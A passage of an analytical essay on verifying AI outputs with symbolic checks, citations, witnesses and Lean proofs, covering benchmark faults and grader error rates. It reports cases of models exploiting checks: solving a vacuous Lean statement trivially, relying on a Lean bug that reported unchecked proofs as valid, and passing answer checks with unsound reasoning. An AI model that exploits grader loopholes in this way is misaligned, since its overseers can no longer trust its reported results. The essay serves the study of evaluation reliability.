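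Ball argues that some semantic requirements can be rewritten as structural ones. Ball doesn't claim that every objective property fits this language, and CAPE uses learned verifiers for logical validity. One example in the paper replaces "well-supported claim", which is semantic, with "every factual statement has a citation to a provided document", which Ball classes as structural. For the hospital, this would mean using requirement 4 in place of requirement 5.

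### What the agreement study measured

To show that context makes requirements objective, Ball had five annotators judge 500 outputs in three ways:

| What the annotators did | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "Is this good medical advice?" | 0.42 | 63.2% |
| Answered whether it recommends only listed drugs and flags contraindications | 0.73 | 84.7% |
| Ran a policy and reported any violation | 0.98 | 98.9% |

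(Kappa discounts chance agreement, which is at least 50% for yes-or-no answers, so 63.2% agreement could give a kappa of 0.26 at most. The annotators must have had a third option, or the last column measures something other than agreement between pairs.)

The rise from 0.42 to 0.73 is fair evidence that people answer a specific question more consistently than a vague one. The 0.98 shows that the check is repeatable, but it is much less informative because the annotators were reporting the result of the same program. They would have agreed just as well about a policy that accepted any answer with an even number of words. To find out whether the policy identifies good medical advice, Ball would have needed to compare its results with doctors' opinions of the same 500 outputs.

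A policy's verdict on an output $y$ can be written as $R(e(y))$, where $e$ extracts the record and $R$ is the rule. The verdict can be wrong because the record misdescribes the output. Even with a perfect record, it can be wrong because the rule differs from what its author wanted, a difference called the fidelity gap. For example, a rule that requires the recommended drug to be on a list will pass an answer that recommends a listed drug for the wrong illness. It will also fail an answer that recommends the right unlisted drug for a patient who is allergic to every suitable drug on the list.

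Extraction errors are fairly rare with good models. Ball reports an error rate of 3.2% for the best single model and 1.4% for several models together, though elsewhere the paper gives extraction accuracy as 94% or 96%, which implies more errors. Five runs of the extraction agreed 99.6% of the time, so most errors must recur on every run.

The model that extracts information for a rule can also make the judgment that the rule appears to make. Karenina's *Templates vs Rubrics*, a guide to a framework for evaluating language models, describes templates that a model fills in and code checks. If a field asks which organ the response names, the model only has to find the word, and the code compares it with "pancreas". But a field can also ask whether the response's explanation of a drug combination is scientifically sound. The model then enters true or false, and the code checks only that the entry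 is "true", so the check is symbolic but the model has made the whole decision. The guide warns that a template made only of such fields loses the deterministic verification that made it reproducible.

Ball's training experiments give more direct evidence of what structural rules leave out. CAPE corrects outputs that break a rule and trains the model on the corrected versions. On three sets of structural rules, the average rate of violations fell from about 35% to 2.5%. The same method did almost nothing for three semantic properties when it used symbolic rules alone:

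| | Soundness of arguments | Validity of proofs | Correctness of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Trained with symbolic rules only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Trained with learned verifiers, three rounds | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Ball's text describes the middle row as at or below the starting scores, but in the table it is slightly above them. Learned verifiers assigned all these scores, which probably inflates the scores of the models in the bottom row. Even so, a model that had learned to follow the structural rules reasoned roughly as well as before.

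There are two reasons to want a replication before relying on any of these numbers. The paper names Llama 4 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, but the Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, have 109 and 400 billion. The sizes in the paper match the Llama 3 family, so it is unclear which models Ball trained. Ball's company, Superficial Labs, also runs CapabilityBench, a registry that rates models against policies, so it has an interest in the conclusion that policies can express most requirements.

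Developers rewrite semantic requirements as structural ones in four main ways, each of which leaves something different unchecked. They fix the context, compare the output with a reference answer, ask for a certificate, or split the requirement into small yes-or-no questions.

### Fixing the context

Fixing the context settles which standard applies, so it can make a subjective requirement objective, but it doesn't necessarily make it structural. For example, one of Ball's rules for customer service is that the assistant should offer to escalate when the customer seems frustrated. A company can define frustration with examples until its staff agree on nearly every case, but somebody still has to read the customer's messages to apply the definition.

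The rule about listed drugs is different because the hospital already has a list, and a drug is either on it or not. Code can flag only some contraindications this way. If the patient's allergies and current medicines are in a database, code can look up known conflicts with the recommended drug, but it will miss a reaction that a nurse recorded only in a free-text note. A fixed context therefore helps a symbolic check more when more of that context is already structured data.

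### Comparing with a reference answer

The most common rewriting in mathematics replaces "the solution is correct" with "the final answer equals the reference answer". It works only when code can compare the two answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a large collection of Chinese school questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. For college exam questions across many subjects, the figure was 45.4%. The school questions' reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the level, compared with about one word in popular benchmarks such as MATH.

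For the remaining questions, a model has to compare the answer with the reference. Two models given the same references agreed well, with a kappa above 0.86 for mathematics and 0.88 for the other subjects. Ball treats this agreement as comparable to the 0.98 for policies. But these models were judging meaning, and Kohli's panel of nine judges showed that models can agree on a wrong judgment.

Comparing an answer with the reference doesn't check the reasoning behind it. If you put points on a circle and join every pair, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. A student who assumes the number doubles with each new point will correctly answer 16 for five points, but will answer 32 for six points, where the correct answer is 31.

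Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured how often models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. They collected solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers from two reasoning models of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students checked the reasoning in every solution in three rounds. The final answer was correct for 117 problems (80.1%), but the reasoning was sound for only 58 (39.7%). Common faults included guessing a general rule from a few examples and assuming the conclusion. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were correct, but none had sound reasoning.

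If the requirement is a sound solution, an answer check wrongly accepts 59 of the 88 unsound solutions here, a false-positive rate of 67%. It rejects none of the 58 sound solutions, because they all reached the right answer. Newer models write proofs much more reliably, so the false-positive rate is probably lower today. If the user only wants the number, the answer check tests exactly that, so there is no fidelity gap.

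### Asking for a witness

A certificate is extra material that makes a claim easy to check. The best kind for code is a witness, an object that proves a claim of existence. Suppose the claim is that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Deciding this can be hard for a large map, but if the model has to supply a colouring, code only needs to check that the two countries at each border have different colours. The claim is true exactly when some colouring passes, so this rewriting has no fidelity gap, provided that the code tests the right condition.

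*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, 50 of which require a witness. Each of these 50 has its own short program that tests the submitted object. A language model drafted the programs, and each had to accept a known correct witness. A program that accepted everything would pass that test too, so people also inspected the code.

A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows what checking a witness can prove. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112. When the side $n$ is a square number, the minimum is $n + 2\sqrt{n} - 3$, so the 25 × 25 grid that *ComBench* uses for the construction needs 32 tiles. Code can confirm that a layout has 32 tiles, that none overlap, and that exactly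 one square in each row and each column is uncovered. This proves that 32 tiles are enough. It doesn't prove that 31 are too few, because that is a claim about every possible layout, and it doesn't prove the answer for the larger grid.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore graded the written proofs separately, using a model with a marking scheme. Here are the results for some of the models on the 50 problems:

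| Model | Average proof score | Witnesses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.9% | 15.0% |

Qwen3.6-35B often found a correct object without being able to prove what the problem asked. In other cases, the grading model scored a proof highly, but the accompanying witness failed the code check. These proofs often had a gap that the grading model had missed, such as asserting that an object exists without fully specifying it.

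The witness also has to be in the required format. A model that describes a correct tiling in words will fail, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that formatting and instruction-following errors lowered one specialised model's score.

A claim about every case has a witness only when it is false, because a single counterexample refutes it. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) used this to create 4,707 problems by removing one condition from each of a set of true theorems. They then asked models to show that the results were false. For example, $p^2 - 1$ is divisible by 24 for every prime $p$ greater than 3. Without the word "prime" this is false, and 9 is a counterexample. A program can check that 9 is greater than 3 and that $9^2 - 1 = 80$ is not divisible by 24.

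A language model wrote these programs too, and some use shortcuts that wouldn't work in general, such as testing a finite number of cases. One of the researchers checked 177 verdicts by hand and confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. None of the four disputed verdicts came from an incorrect program. That is a much lower error rate than the learned verifiers of proofs achieved, though the task is also much narrower. (A formal proof is a certificate that can also cover true claims about every case.)

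### Asking for citations

A citation is a weaker kind of certificate. It identifies a source, but finding that source doesn't establish whether it supports the claim or whether the claim is true.

Under Requirement 4, the hospital's assistant must cite a supplied document for every factual sentence. "Every sentence has a citation" is a structural requirement because code can split the text into sentences and look for a document's name after each one. But some sentences, such as requests, need no citation, and identifying the factual ones is a semantic task.

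The hospital could instead restrict what the assistant can write. For example, it could require all factual sentences to go under "findings", where every entry needs a source, and the recommendation to be one of "full dose", "reduced dose" or "do not give". The assistant would then have nowhere to put an uncited claim, so code could check requirement 4 completely. But the assistant couldn't recommend anything unusual, such as half a dose now and another blood test tomorrow.

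Requirement 5 is that the cited passages support the sentences that cite them. Code can check that a source exists and that a quotation appears in it word for word. Recent studies have measured how much these checks miss.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations that three open-weight models produced while answering unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% pointed to a record that didn't exist. A model judge found that 15.9% of the real citations did not support the claim at all, and many others supported only part of it. One answer gave a roughly correct figure for how well a COVID-19 vaccine works but cited a study of eye disease that never mentions vaccines.

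A second judge from a different company gave a rate of 10.6%, and a small check by people without medical training also flagged fewer citations than the first judge did. The judges mostly read titles and abstracts, but a test with full texts gave a similar rate, 16.1%. At first, the existence check counted a source as missing whenever the database temporarily refused a request, which made invented citations seem more than ten times as common as they were.

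Existence checks are still worth running because models often invent references in some fields. Jeong cites an estimate that about 54% of the references in one set of model-written mathematics were fabricated.

In reports based on web searches, there is a larger gap between how often cited sources exist and how often they support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and model judges rated at least 80% of the pages relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. When GPT-5.4 was allowed 150 tool calls instead of 2, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while almost every link still worked. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%.

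Those figures may be too pessimistic. The parser applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in it, so some failures involve sentences with no citation of their own. The judge also failed claims when it was uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark in which 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims.

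The measured rate of support also depends on whether one counts responses or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These figures are compatible because a response is fully supported only if every statement in it is. At that 30% rate, if errors are independent, a response with five statements has a $0.7^5$, or 17%, chance of being fully supported.

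The study closest to the hospital's case required exact quotations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections from four clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Code split the answers into sentences, and a model picked out those that made a claim. Code then checked that each claim had a citation and that the quotation appeared in the source, allowing small differences in formatting. Finally, a model judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. The table gives percentages of each model's claims:

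| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Support found in quotation or elsewhere in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

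The symbolic checks identified Claude Haiku 4.5 as a poor performer. They gave almost the same result for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, even though GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported about twice as many claims as Claude Opus 5's. Most of Claude's failures were quotations that left out part of the claim. In one answer, it advised a pregnant patient to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but the quotation it gave recommended the aspirin without including when to start.

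The last column shows that the evidence missing from the quotations was often in the sections the model had read. So an inadequate quotation is only weak evidence that a claim is false, though a busy doctor can't use it to confirm the claim at a glance. Telling the models explicitly that quotations must support every point improved most of their scores but did not close the gap.

The figures for support depend on the judge's verdicts. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing those verdicts, and each agreed with the judge about as well as with the other researcher (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81, against 0.85). Judging support may be harder in other fields. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system for legal answers in which code checks the form of each citation and a model checks its support. Measured against the labels of two annotators trained in law, the model caught 87.5% of the claims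 that needed attention, and about 80% of its warnings were justified. But when it had to choose among four verdicts, it matched the annotators only 45.8% of the time. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models tend to accept a citation to the right case but the wrong page.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, asks whether a source is adequate for the reader's intended use, as well as whether it supports the claim. A 2009 guideline may fully support a sentence about dosing that later trials have overturned. Code can compare the guideline's date with a cutoff, but it can't tell whether the newer evidence changes the advice for a particular patient.

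Part of requirement 5 can still become structural, because some of the hospital's sources are data. Instead of writing "Kidney function is normal," the assistant could fill in fields for the test, its date and the result. Code could confirm that the values match the laboratory's database and that no later result exists. If the hospital defines normal as an eGFR of at least 60, code could also reject "normal" when the latest value is 34. These checks would catch the outdated kidney result that a citation check lets through. They would not work for a sentence that summarises two pages of a treatment guideline, because its meaning can't be reduced to a few values and a threshold.

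### Splitting a requirement into parts

The remaining way is to replace one broad judgement with several narrow ones, as rubrics do. For each question in *OpenBioRQ*, a model writes five to eight criteria before any grading. One question is whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer must mention a particular mechanism, acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid claiming that any has been proven. A model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and code takes a weighted average of the verdicts.

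Using fixed criteria instead of general ratings raised the correlation between two model judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. This gain in consistency has the same limitation as Ball's agreement study. Jeong has not yet compared the scores with those of medical experts, and two judges will also agree about a badly chosen criterion. The criteria also remain semantic, because whether an answer "acknowledges" something depends on what its sentences mean.

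Logical validity splits in an especially tidy way. An argument is valid if every step follows from the premises and the earlier steps, so Guo and colleagues define the verdict on a solution with $n$ steps as

$$V = v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_n,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if step $i$ follows and 0 if it doesn't. Code can do the multiplication, but deciding each $v_i$ is the original problem on a smaller scale. The smaller scale does help a learned verifier. When Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash check each step separately, its F1 score for detecting flawed solutions rose from 75.9 to 83.4.

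Splitting an argument into steps also gives the verifier more chances to reject a good argument. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will reject $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of valid ten-step arguments. If it also misses 20% of bad steps, a ten-step argument with one bad step will pass about 17% of the time, since the verifier must miss that step and accept the other nine.

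Sometimes, though, the parts of a semantic requirement are structural. "The dose is right" splits into three checks: the weight matches the patient's record, the rate matches the guideline's table for that drug, and the dose equals the weight times the rate. The first check would catch the wrong weight that the arithmetic check missed. None of the three establishes whether the table applies to this patient.

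The hospital could try the same with requirement 6, that the recommendation follows from the findings. It could write its guidance as a decision table, with entries such as "eGFR below 60: reduced dose" and "allergy to the drug: do not give". Code could then work out the recommendation from the findings and compare it with the assistant's. But the hospital would then have a recommendation from the code for every patient the table covers, and would need the assistant's argument only for patients the table leaves out, such as someone with failing kidneys and an infection that only a full dose will treat.

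## Does formal proof make logical validity a structural property?

A witness can prove that something exists, and a counterexample can refute a claim about every case, but neither can prove such a claim. A formal proof can, using an argument written in a symbolic language. Each line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so code can check every line by its form. If people could write any valid argument this way, a symbolic check could replace the learned verifiers that accepted so many invalid proofs.

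### Finding a proof and checking one

Logicians usually study this question in first-order logic, a language with variables, predicates such as "x is an antibiotic", and the words "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists". A first-order statement is valid if it is true no matter what its predicates mean or what objects exist. An argument is valid if the statement "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is valid.

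In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can determine for every first-order statement whether it is valid. Like Rice's theorem, this result holds because no algorithm can determine which programs finish. For any program, one can write a first-order statement with the program's instructions as premises and "the program finishes" as its conclusion. The statement is valid exactly when the program finishes.

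Checking a written proof is much easier. Suppose a formal system has the following rule: from a line of the form "for all x, if P(x) then Q(x)" and a line of the form P(t), you may write Q(t). P and Q can be any predicates, and t can be the name of any object. If d is the name of a drug, this is a three-line proof:

$$
\begin{aligned}
1.\quad & \forall x\,(\text{Antibiotic}(x) \to \text{Adjust}(x)) && \text{premise}\\
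2.\quad & \text{Antibiotic}(d) && \text{premise}\\
3.\quad & \text{Adjust}(d) && \text{from lines 1 and 2}
\end{aligned}
$$

To check line 3, a program compares line 1 with the rule, which sets P to "Antibiotic" and Q to "Adjust". Line 2 must then be "Antibiotic" with a name in brackets. Line 2 is Antibiotic(d), so line 3 must be Adjust(d). Line 3 matches, so the program accepts the proof.

A faulty version of the argument concludes that this drug is an antibiotic because it needs a dose adjustment. Line 2 becomes Adjust(d) and line 3 becomes Antibiotic(d). Line 1 still sets P to "Antibiotic", so line 2 doesn't fit and the program rejects the proof. The program would give the same two verdicts if the predicates were called F and G, because it never uses their meaning.

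Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid first-order statement has a formal proof. A program can therefore list all possible proofs, shortest first, and check each one. If the statement is valid, the program will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, the program may search forever, and a long unsuccessful search doesn't show that no proof exists.

For some restricted kinds of statement, an algorithm can always decide validity. In the antibiotic argument, for example, each predicate describes a single object. Two such predicates divide objects into at most four kinds, so a program can try every combination of kinds that might exist. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) use similarly restricted languages to generate logic problems for language models, but they still drop any question their solver cannot settle.

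A checker's rejection shows only that the lines are not a proof under that checker's rules. Juran and colleagues give an example with the premises "a", "a implies b", "b implies c" and so on up to "e implies f". If the only rule derives "b" from "a" and "a implies b", there is one way to reach "f" without wasted steps. Adding a rule that merges "a implies b" and "b implies c" into "a implies c" raises the number to 42. A checker without the merging rule would reject 41 of these proofs, although every step in them is sound. The writer of a formal proof therefore has to fill in steps that a human reader would accept without comment.

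Validity is a structural property for an argument that is already in a formal language and comes with a proof. Any loss of fidelity comes from translating the original argument into that language.

### What Lean's kernel certifies

Lean is a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Its logic is richer than first-order logic, but it keeps the same division between finding a proof and checking one. People and models can use any method to find a proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks each step. This is the antibiotic argument in Lean:

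```lean
theorem needs_adjustment (Drug : Type) (Antibiotic Adjust : Drug → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Antibiotic x → Adjust x) (d : Drug) (h2 : Antibiotic d) :
    Adjust d :=
  h1 d h2
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which includes the premises h1 and h2. The last line is the proof, which applies h1 to the drug d and the premise h2. The kernel accepts the proof whether or not antibiotics on the ward need a dose adjustment.

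The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. As Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the formal statement may differ in meaning from the problem it came from, or the original problem may itself be wrong. One problem, for example, asks for a proof of a formula that has two of its variables swapped.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20, a bug in the proof-search command `apply?` could make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek claimed for its DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model relied on this bug. Another command, `native_decide`, relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of false statements. Lean's developers have fixed the `apply?` bug, and the Lean community has released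 a stricter checker that allows only a short list of axioms and forbids `native_decide`. Engineers can repair software faults like these without deciding what any theorem means.

### Faults in formal statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test theorem-proving models. Other teams have copied, corrected and updated some of these collections, so the audit covered 13 versions. The researchers wrote programs that flag suspicious patterns in a problem statement. One program looks for a subtraction a − b between natural numbers and reports a finding if it cannot prove that b is no larger than a.

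| Benchmark | Versions | Problems in all versions | Findings | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Most findings are only warnings. The team labelled 55 warnings about ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real. The 398 certified faults are more certain because a program confirmed each one, for example by finding values that make the statement false.

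Exactly half of the certified faults are axioms, all of them in ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model can cite it instead of proving the result. An axiom can still be true, and one of the paper's examples is: −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1. Excluding the axioms, there is about one certified fault for every 52 problems. This isn't an error rate for any benchmark, because the same fault can appear in several versions and code can certify only some kinds of fault.

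Three examples show how a statement can go wrong. The first is a textbook exercise about groups, which are sets with an operation similar to multiplication. It asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p, and "normal" is a symmetry condition.) The usual proof shows that there can be only one subgroup with 13 elements. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312, so a model can choose p = 1. The subgroup then has a single element, which makes it automatically normal and leaves almost nothing to prove.

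An early version of a CombiBench problem was vacuous, meaning nothing could satisfy its hypotheses. The problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", the Lean statement required that no number smaller than N be a period. But in Lean, zero counts as a period of every word, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word can meet the requirement, so any claim about words that do is trivially true. A model used this contradiction to "solve" the olympiad problem in a few lines. The statement should have excluded only periods between 1 and N − 1.

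The last example comes from truncated subtraction. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. One problem defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for a day t between 1 and 6, and asks when P is 160. The answer is day 2:

$$2^2 - 12 \times 2 + 180 = 4 - 24 + 180 = 160.$$

The Lean version declares t to be a natural number, so 4 − 24 becomes 0 and P becomes 180. The statement that P is 160 exactly when t is 2 is then false, so no model can prove it.

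These faults can raise or lower a benchmark score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems whose faults had made them unprovable. Two older proving models had solved none of the original versions, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Scores on ProofNet, however, fell when the team used a version in which people had repaired statements that were too weak.

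The programs in the audit never read the original problem, so they can't determine whether a Lean statement captures its meaning. The Sylow statement contains no suspicious arithmetic, its hypotheses don't conflict, and it has a correct proof. Someone has to compare the statement with the exercise to find the fault.

Language models can make that comparison, but the models in the audit did it poorly. The team gave them 92 problems with known labels and asked about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 caught 91%, and 24% of the errors it reported were real. Both had F1 scores below 0.2 on mistakes in translating a problem's logic. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

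Human experts misjudge statements too. The paper's main example of a missing hypothesis is a theorem about linear maps between vector spaces. Its Lean version omits the condition that one of the spaces has finite dimension, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the theorem needs. But the theorem holds for every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library assumes, so the Lean version is true and more general than the exercise.

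### Translating ordinary reasoning

Lean's library already defines groups, periods and vector spaces. Arguments about tax law or medicine have no such library, so a system that checks them has to formalize the vocabulary and background knowledge as well as the steps.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate its own reasoning into first-order logic, one step at a time. The solver Z3 then tested whether each step followed from what came before. If a step neither followed nor contradicted anything, the model proposed extra premises from the source text or from common sense, and Z3 tested the step again.

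One example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The reasoning includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, because the formal version has no premise connecting birth years with ages. The model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and Z3 then confirms the step.

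Even logic this simple is easy to misread. Feng and colleagues write that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", the added premise would contradict it. But the premise only limits Charlie's age to 18, which is compatible with an age of 15 or less, so Z3 should classify the claim as unsupported, not contradictory.

The system certified a minority of the reasoning in all three fields:

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
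|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

For logic puzzles, a pass is useful evidence that the answer is correct. For biomedical questions, a pass raises the chance of a correct answer only three percentage points above the model's baseline accuracy. Feng and colleagues measured precision on final answers, so the figures don't show how often the steps were valid. When the model could revise reasoning that had failed, pass rates rose to 25–60%, and precision stayed above 85%.

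The solver depended heavily on premises the model added. When Feng and colleagues stopped the model from adding any, only 3.3% of the reasoning on logic puzzles passed, along with 2.9% on biomedicine and 0.6% on tax law. A separate check by a model found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable. So Z3's part of the verdict is reliable, but most passes also depend on a model's judgement about what is true. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee that either the original reasoning or the premises are correct.

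*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi et al., 2026) translates less of the reasoning into logic. A model converts the reasoning into a trace, which lists each step with its type and the earlier steps it uses. Code redoes the computations, checks that no step relies on a later one, and tests any constraint the model wrote as a formula. Another model call judges the assumptions, the deductions and the final conclusion.

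A deduction in the trace has to name a rule, such as the one that derives "B" from "A" and "A implies B". A model still judges the deduction, because the premises are in English and code can recognise the pattern only if both premises use exactly the same words for A. If one premise is "kidney function is poor" and the other begins "if the patient has renal impairment", the model has to decide whether these mean the same thing.

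The translation can hide errors. If the reasoning breaks a constraint in the problem, a model that has seen the reasoning may leave that constraint out of the translation so that the reasoning makes sense. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a model extract the facts and constraints from the problem before it sees any reasoning.

The share of checks that code can perform varies greatly with the subject. On AIME problems, code performed 80.7% of the checks on computation steps. On CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships in short stories, it performed 2.8%. Zhong and colleagues tested the verifier separately on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and it accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. When they replaced the code's checks with a model's judgements, the number of correct answers on 30 AIME problems fell from 27 to 25, a difference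 too small to be strong evidence.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check answers to mathematics problems without an answer key. The system takes the most common of eight answers from a model and translates the problem and that answer into a Lean statement. It then checks the translation and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the system accepts the answer.

On the problems Chen and colleagues used for training, this Lean procedure had a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it passed were wrong. Its recall was 88.0%. A model judge had lower precision (75.9%) but higher recall (96.1%). Chen and colleagues attribute the Lean procedure's errors to the steps before the proof check, such as translation. Ordinary rule-based checkers are much more precise, but they compare an answer with a trusted key and don't have to translate the problem.

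The Lean check in JURY-RL also tests only the answer. A program that searches for a proof can prove a true conclusion without using the model's argument, so a correct answer can pass even if that argument was invalid. To check the argument itself, a system has to translate each step faithfully, as VeriCoT tries to do, and it can mistranslate any of them.

### Reviewing a statement instead of a proof

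These worries can be answered well, at least in mathematics, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof and so far easier to review. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line using only whole numbers, addition and powers, while its published proof is more than a hundred pages long. With a complete formal proof, a reviewer would need to read only the statement and its definitions, and the kernel would check the rest.

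That saving matters more now that models can write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Only some of the results have formal versions, and OpenAI warns in its notes that the others may contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

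It is unclear whether any of the three withdrawn papers had a formal proof. If a formal proof had covered a paper's whole argument, a proof checker would have rejected any invalid step. An error in the statement being proved could still have survived if the mistaken statement was provable. The prose could also have contained an error that the formal proof did not.

Even if none of the three papers had a formal proof, three is too few to show that formal proof prevents such errors. Three in 722 is also not a reliable error rate, because experts can't read that many papers in a day.

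When a paper has formal proofs, mathematicians can concentrate on its statements, though even a short statement can be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

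The reply holds best when the statement uses familiar definitions and its reviewers understand both the mathematics and Lean's conventions. If a statement needs new definitions, reviewers have to check those too. Even a standard definition can cause trouble. In the periodic-word problem, the fault came from how Lean's library treats zero.

Reviewers can also test a statement by trying small cases or asking for a proof that some object satisfies all the hypotheses. No word satisfied the CombiBench hypotheses, so trying to find one would probably have revealed the fault. An unexpectedly short proof of a hard problem is another warning that the statement may be faulty.

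This kind of care is practical for a famous theorem, which many experts will want to examine. It is much harder to apply to the 5,560 statements in FormalMath, or to a system that translates a new problem every few seconds. In those cases, a model usually does the reviewing, so the reliability of the whole check depends on that model.

The reply is weakest when the statement is longer than the proof. In the Lean version of the antibiotic argument, the statement takes three lines and the proof is `h1 d h2`. The hospital's requirement 6, that the recommendation follows from the findings, is similar. Its formal statement would have to include the patient's findings, the relevant parts of the treatment guideline, and definitions of terms such as "severe". The proof might then take only a few lines, which a doctor could have checked without help.

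The hospital could review its formal version of the guideline once and reuse it for every patient. But each new answer would involve new findings, and someone would have to confirm that their formal version matched the patient's records. The kernel would reject a recommendation that didn't follow from the premises, but it wouldn't detect that the premises omitted the patient's allergy.

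## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of grader?

The error rates so far describe graders that judge a fixed set of outputs. In training, a grader's verdicts change the model, which then produces different outputs for the grader to judge.

In RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, then calculates how far each reward $r_i$ is above or below the group's average:

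$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

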